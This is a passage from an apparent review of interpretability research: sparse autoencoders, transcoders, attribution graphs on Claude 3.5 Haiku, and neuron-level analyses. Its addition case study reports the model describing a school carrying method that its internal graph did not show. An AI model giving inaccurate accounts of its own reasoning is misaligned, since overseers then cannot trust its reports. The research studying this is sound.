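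Many studies score a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its parts, instead of only the connections that the search selected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. With counterfactual ablation, each band's own connections had a small but significant advantage on that band, but the advantage was not significant with zero or mean ablation.

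The two studies are compatible, since Rai and colleagues changed how the task was posed and Makou and colleagues changed only which tokens appeared in it. Together they show that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether the mechanism is the same. When neither circuit in a pair transferred, Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 45%, which is higher than the overlap between bands in Makou and colleagues' largest model. Both teams relied on testing each circuit on the other condition's prompts, which is much more informative, but the result can depend on the direction of the test. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones, apparently because the circuits for rare tokens were larger.

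### Whether there must be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues discuss the possibility that having several incompatible explanations of a model is not a problem, because an explanation might only have to predict what the model will do or help people change it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in the dispute over patching single directions in a layer's activations. They replied that even if such a patch activates a route the model does not normally use, people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour.

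*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this view but notes that claims of usefulness also need controls and error estimates. Shlegeris goes further and would drop measures of faithfulness, judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

How much it matters whether a circuit is unique depends on what it is used for. Either of two equally good circuits can be used to predict a model's answers to similar prompts. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by disabling a circuit needs to know about both, because the one left intact may keep producing the behaviour.

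## Learned features and attribution graphs

The circuits that ACDC and similar algorithms return usually consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. These parts are so large that the circuit doesn't show what each one computes. Single neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic. Researchers have therefore trained a second model to break activations down into learned features, which are units meant to have clearer meanings, and then looked for circuits among these features.

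### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, and a layer with only two neurons is enough to show how it would work. Each activation vector of this layer is a point in a plane. If the network has to keep track of three features, it can give each one its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

d(1) = (1, 0), d(2) = (−0.5, 0.87), d(3) = (−0.5, −0.87).

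A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The readings below assume that each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

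A single active feature comes through perfectly, two come through at half strength, and three cancel out, so the arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together. That is plausible for language, since most concepts are absent from most texts. The arrangement also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron (the first coordinate) responds to all three features and the second responds to two of them, even though each direction represents one feature.

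Real layers have thousands of dimensions, enough for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, so features interfere with each other much less than in two dimensions. A 2022 paper in Anthropic's online interpretability series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studied superposition in toy networks small enough to understand fully. Superposition in large models remains a hypothesis.

### The sparse autoencoder

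If the hypothesis is right, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations:

f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · x + b(i)),

where e(i) and b(i) are learned weights. The list is called the sparse code because most of its entries should be zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions d(i) and a constant c:

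x̂ = c + Σ_i f(i) · d(i).

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f(i) · |d(i)|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

If the three directions above are used as both encoder and decoder weights, with no constants and λ = 0.1, then the input x = (2, 0) gives dot products of 2, −1 and −1, so its code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 · d(1) = (2, 0), which matches x exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild x exactly, but its penalty is 0.5, so the code with one feature has the lower loss. The penalty also causes what researchers call shrinkage, where training makes feature values slightly too small. In this example, lowering the 2 to 1.95 adds an error of only 0.0025 but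 reduces the penalty by 0.005.

The loss does not measure whether the learned features are meaningful. Researchers hope that if the network's own features are sparse, a sparse reconstruction will find them, but they can check this only after training, by looking at what activates each learned feature and what happens when they change it.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024 it was unclear whether this would work on anything but small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

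One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to similar bridges and other sights. The feature also responds to text about the bridge in other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

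Researchers tested a feature for errors in code more thoroughly. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on correct code, the model produced a made-up error message. When they reduced it on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have had without the fault. Experiments like these are good evidence for a label because the researchers chose the label by looking only at what activates the feature, and it also predicted the feature's effects.

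For 82% of a random sample of the SAE's features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the features were not simply copies of individual neurons. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

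### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

The three SAEs' reconstructions are incomplete, with up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Adding features helps less than the totals suggest, because many are dead, meaning they never become active. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead, leaving about 12 million usable.

An SAE can capture most of the variance in a layer's activations and still lose much of the information that later layers use. In 2024, OpenAI researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, and the model's performance fell to roughly that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

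The features can also be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no learned feature that was active on all twelve. Features from larger dictionaries tended to be even narrower, a problem called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. An SAE can use one fewer active feature on texts about New York by building the direction for "U.S. city" into its New York feature. If it does the same for Los Angeles, the general feature in effect means "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles", and someone who relied on its label would miss the exceptions.

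In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe on a model's raw activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built from SAE features. The tests included kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. As a result, the team reduced its basic research on SAEs, though it kept them as a tool. The comparison favours probes in one respect, because someone had already chosen the concept and labelled examples of it. SAEs might still help people find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the results make it hard to argue that they give a generally better view of what a model represents.

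### From transcoders to a replacement model

Another drawback of SAEs for circuit research is that they break down a layer's activations but not its computation. An SAE feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the size of the effect depends on everything else that is active.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to imitate the MLP layer. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the layer's input and tries to produce the layer's output. In the notation of *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to biological models, the loss is

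|x̂ − MLP(x)|² + λ Σ_i z(i),

where z(i) is the activation of feature i. The path from one transcoder feature to a later one no longer passes through any neurons. Along the residual stream, the connection between them is a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's decoder direction with the second feature's encoder direction.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

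ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W(k→ℓ) · a(k),

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, which makes circuits shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all meant Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer circuit doesn't show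 this interaction, which may also occur in the model.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for every MLP layer and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for an 18-layer research model on varied text, and it chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. They had excluded tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. However, errors build up from layer to layer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still cites the 50% figure.

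Researchers disagree about whether transcoders are the best way to simplify MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than keeping only strongly active neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), however, transcoders distorted the model's output substantially more than layers reduced to their most active neurons, including variants with a similar reconstruction error.

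### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer very well. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for one prompt at a time and draw a map, called an attribution graph, of how the corrected version arrives at its output:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the divisors used in layer normalisation. From here on, these are constants.
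2. At each layer and position, they subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as an error node. An error node feeds into later nodes, but it has no inputs of its own and no interpretation.
3. They compute how much each active feature, input token and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
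5. They label the remaining features and group those that play a similar role on this prompt into supernodes.
6. They change the activations of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the corrected model's activations and output are identical to the original model's. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

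Freezing attention and normalisation is what makes the third step simple. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, whether along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. The contributions to t sum to its input. In a made-up version of the Dallas graph, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a "capital" feature an activation of 3, both with a weight of 0.5 to a feature called "say Austin". They contribute 2 and 1.5. If an error node adds 0.5, the total is 4, and so is the activation of "say Austin", provided that 4 is above the threshold.

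Pruning takes indirect effects into account as well. It rescales the incoming contributions at each node, ignoring their signs, so that they sum to one. "Texas" then supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", "capital" 37.5% and the error node 12.5%. Suppose the logit of "Austin" gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 40% directly from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the answer is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, while "capital" has 0.225 and the error node 0.075. If R is the matrix of all these shares, the sum over paths of every length is

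R + R² + R³ + … = (I − R)⁻¹ − I,

with I the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence. This typically removes nine nodes in ten, though a pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The same shares show how much of a graph is unexplained. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that bypasses error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient, giving partial credit to nodes whose input is partly explained. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for transcoders trained layer by layer. Improvements since then have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) changed how the layers share a fixed budget of active features, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness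 by 0.008.

Grouping and labelling take the most judgement. For example, on a prompt about an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "Digital". Only the word's first letter matters for writing the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated both the grouping and the labelling.

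The final step is necessary because the corrected model can give the same answer as the original for different reasons. The interventions support the graphs, but only roughly. Across pairs of features, the first feature's influence on the second in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged more with each further layer. The design also guarantees part of the agreement. To avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features below that layer cannot change in ways that contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important test.

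### Three behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the Dallas prompt, the graph contains two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

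In the most convincing experiment, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features active on a second prompt, about Oakland, and substituted them for the Texas features on the original prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Replacing the state would not have produced the matching capital if the model had memorised the answer as a whole. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. Arora and colleagues found very similar steps among the neurons of a Llama model.

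In the second case, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like", which introduces the comparison with a rabbit. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

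To test whether this happened in more than one poem, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the inserted word, usually rewording the rest of the line to fit. In the carrot poem, inserting "green" worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or it planned words for which the transcoder had no features.

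The third case is the sum 36 + 59, which the model works out along parallel paths. One path is approximate and leads to features for a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 kept the answer's rough size but changed the output to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

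Between the digits and the sum are features that work like entries in an addition table. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such a step is unavoidable in a transcoder. A feature adds up separate inputs from the two numbers, p(x) for the first and q(y) for the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. For any such feature,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

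A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both pairs on the left, but then it must also be active for at least one pair on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6. The feature therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that each recognise a narrower set of pairs.

The model also uses its addition table outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Adding a volume's number to 1959 gives its year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1, but the graph showed no sign of that method.

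### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose to publish cases where the method worked, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The one-quarter estimate is informal, but it is more useful than the case studies for judging whether the method would work on a new prompt.

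The main gap in the graphs is attention. They take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why it moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. It omits the key fact that "Sally" came after "Aunt" the first time, which analyses of induction heads in toy models had explained years before. The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified the right option.

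Error nodes can also prevent a graph from explaining a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused it. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not tell what triggered the refusal.

Inactive features can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why these features were off, but the attribution graph shows only active features. Researchers can find the inactive ones by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, but only if they already suspect such a mechanism.

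Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one data-centre GPU, and one for the 9B version about 3,800 hours. Anthropic has released software for building attribution graphs on open models, and its researchers have since used the graphs in audits of newer models.

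### Explaining attention patterns

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an account of attention. Before the final rescaling, the score a head gives to a pair of positions depends on the residual stream at both. If each stream is a sum of features, multiplying out the two sums splits the score into one term for every pair of features:

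score = Σ_i Σ_j f(i) · g(j) · [d(i)ᵀ W d(j)] + remaining terms,

where f(i) and g(j) are feature activations at the position that attends and the position it attends to, d(i) and d(j) are their directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, which indicates which heads are worth examining.

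On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads match features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the second "Aunt" with similar features at "Sally". They also tend to attend to names in general. When Kamath and colleagues removed the features from the "Sally" side of the match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on option B, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice. It remained unclear what activates the feature, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from the question.

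They also found a mechanism they had not expected. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they conflict. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares, as one might guess. When they replaced the yellow features that these heads read with red ones, the answer changed to "No". The same heads also responded to correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, and to incorrect ones, so they may check for consistency more generally.

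To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream, giving up the simple linear connections across MLP layers that transcoders provide. The method also does not fully explain attention patterns, because positions compete for a head's attention and a high score at one position matters only relative to the scores at the others.

Others have tried to replace the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with thousands of simple heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Lorsa recovered cleaner versions of known types of head, including induction heads. The research group OpenMOSS later combined it with transcoders, so that both kinds of layer have interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, can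 draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and has published one for the Dallas prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks directly for the small set of dimensions in which a head compares queries and keys. In two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, it located the dimensions that some heads use to recognise categories of words and to track which items belong together.

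### Predicting which features steer the model

Even with a complete graph, a researcher may not be able to predict from a feature's label what changing the feature will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model has to name the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words for green in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

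The difference comes from what each feature connects to. The first feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature did change the answer, to the code for blue.

Finding these connections is harder than reading off the fixed weights between features. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, and many of the largest weights link features that are never active together. Anthropic's researchers therefore scale each weight V(i→j) by how often and how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

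V(i→j) · E[a(i) · a(j)] / E[a(j)],

where E is the average over many texts. This removes most of the irrelevant connections, but it also discards cases in which one feature regularly keeps another from becoming active.

To test whether the connections help, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

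| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Also the words it favours directly | 0.446 |
| Texts and the features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus 4.7 did little better than chance with only the texts, which are the usual basis for a label. The connections helped more than the favoured words did, though ten groups are a small sample. Even with all the information, the right feature was on average about a third of the way down the ranking.

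## Neurons as the units of explanation

Researchers have to train learned features separately, and these features come with reconstruction errors, splitting and absorption. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because most believed a model's own neurons were too tangled to interpret. In 2026, groups at the research lab Transluce, the company Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows programme argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

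### Before and after the output projection

Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used the outputs of an MLP layer's output projection, which combines the neurons' activations with their fixed vectors. These outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status.

Suppose a layer has three neurons whose vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 1). If only the first neuron is active, with an activation of 2, the output is (2, 2). This one neuron makes both output coordinates nonzero, and either of the other two neurons would do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 4,096 output coordinates mixes the activations of 14,336 neurons. The activations are not mixed in this way, because the layer's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

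Arora and colleagues measured how much this matters, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They scored every unit by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activation. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, SAE features still needed somewhat fewer units than neurons. With RelP instead, the difference disappeared. Keeping only about 200 of some 459,000 neurons then preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and ablating only those neurons removed it almost completely.

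The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention layers, which have to carry the subject's number to the verb, ran as usual. The score also covers only the contrast between singular and plural verb forms, in four sentence patterns. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

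### The Dallas circuit in neurons

For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. After excluding 12 by hand, they had 257 neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups they were looking for, and their final diagram omits 91% of the traced neurons.

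The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggest, while the "state" group did not change it. Because the researchers chose the factor separately for each group, the experiment shows how a group can affect the answer, but is weaker evidence of how much it normally contributes.

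A test on 50 such questions is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in connection with state capitals, had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. On most of the questions, varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

### InceptionV1 reread

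A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if none of them has a clear meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that most neurons do have a clear meaning. He coauthored *Zoom In*, the paper that made neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. He now thinks he and his colleagues misinterpreted the neuron.

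The Chinese press article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes the new reading in detail. The neuron responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, the fronts of cars, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. On this account, the whiskers and fur in the 2020 pictures came from the procedure used to generate them. The network had trained on many cats and dogs, so the search for the image that most activated the neuron tended to produce animal features. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to how real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most.

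*Zoom In* also contained a circuit that seemed to show superposition. A car feature in one layer fed into several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads this combination, and that it is the only such circuit he has seen. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera head-on, and they pass this information to both car and dog circuits.

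In the early work, almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer could be interpreted, the worst result of any layer. Cammarata reports that in an improved architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, though he found that neurons there spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

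His team also tried to force superposition by shrinking one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. All ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to broader features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for particular angles. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated features whenever they have too few neurons. But this may have been an easy case, because superposition works only for features that are rarely active together, and curves are common in photographs.

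### One main job per pole

For language models, Cammarata's best-known figure is that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, an activation is the product of two parts,

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the residual stream as the layer reads it, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The first part works as a gate. If g · x is 4, the gate is about 3.9, and the activation is 7.9 when u · x is 2 and −7.9 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.1 in size. A neuron can therefore add its vector on one set of texts and subtract it on another.

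A neuron may have two unrelated jobs even if each of its poles has only one. Of all the poles in Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. If a neuron's poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

These estimates come from preliminary audits, and he acknowledges that they depend on thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more functions if weak activations count. An auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one function or two. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. Even so, the estimates differ greatly from earlier results. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure, and in the same year the median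 neuron in Anthropic's study of a one-layer model was rated 0 out of 14. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron's examples can therefore look unrelated to someone who sees only the end of training. But almost any two topics can be linked by a long enough chain, so observing how a neuron changes during training is much better evidence than reconstructing a plausible chain afterwards.

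### The weakest 92.2% of activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied measurements to go with the essay, which comes from the same company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of these experts, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

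For each token, the chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This means that the weak activations on any one token contribute little to the average prediction. It does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the selection changes from token to token. A small change in the average can also hide serious damage to something the model rarely has to do.

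The experiment left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is counted. If all active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%, which is still a small minority but noticeably more than 7.8%.

inneratom-ai also applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The absolute number rose in every family.

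| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The count of 286,000 neurons for one token and Arora and colleagues' count of 200 for a verb are based on different measures. The first uses loss, which reflects everything that goes into predicting the next token, including that it should be an English verb at all. The second uses the logit difference between "has" and "have", which reflects only what separates those two words.

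inneratom-ai raises a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. A neuron in an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends there, and this sorting can make it look more selective than it is. In two such models, sorting the tokens into similar groups with a standard clustering algorithm, in place of the router, made the neurons look almost as selective. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was not one of the two, and its router depends much less on which token it is dealing with, so the objection may not apply there.

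### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also redefined what counts as a neuron having several meanings. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into what they call modes, rather than asking mainly whether the texts that activate it resemble each other. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This definition is more useful for explaining circuits, since a neuron that responds to three topics but always plays the same role does little to complicate the explanation. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

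They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would become active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** The second model predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to undo.
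- **Writing new text.** Text written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy. Random passages seldom mention Colorado, so even a vague description such as "American states" would usually pick out the right text. A harder test would replace the random passages with ones about Utah.

The simulation test is stricter, but its score is a percentage of the recoverable damage only. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and at most 8 of them are recoverable, a score of 73% means recovering 5.8 units, or 58% of the total damage. The score also doesn't cover weaker activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this restriction by their finding that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The result from newly written text is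 impressive as a prediction, but Cammarata's own account of 4e:55 shows that the input that excites a neuron most can be a poor guide to what the neuron usually does.

These findings depend on which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters points out that interpretability was supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, and would like to see the same tests run on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post also proposes a minimum standard that people should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

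### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) mainly studied neurons' outputs. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" on both a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. Its existing machine-written description covers only when it is active and does not mention the name.

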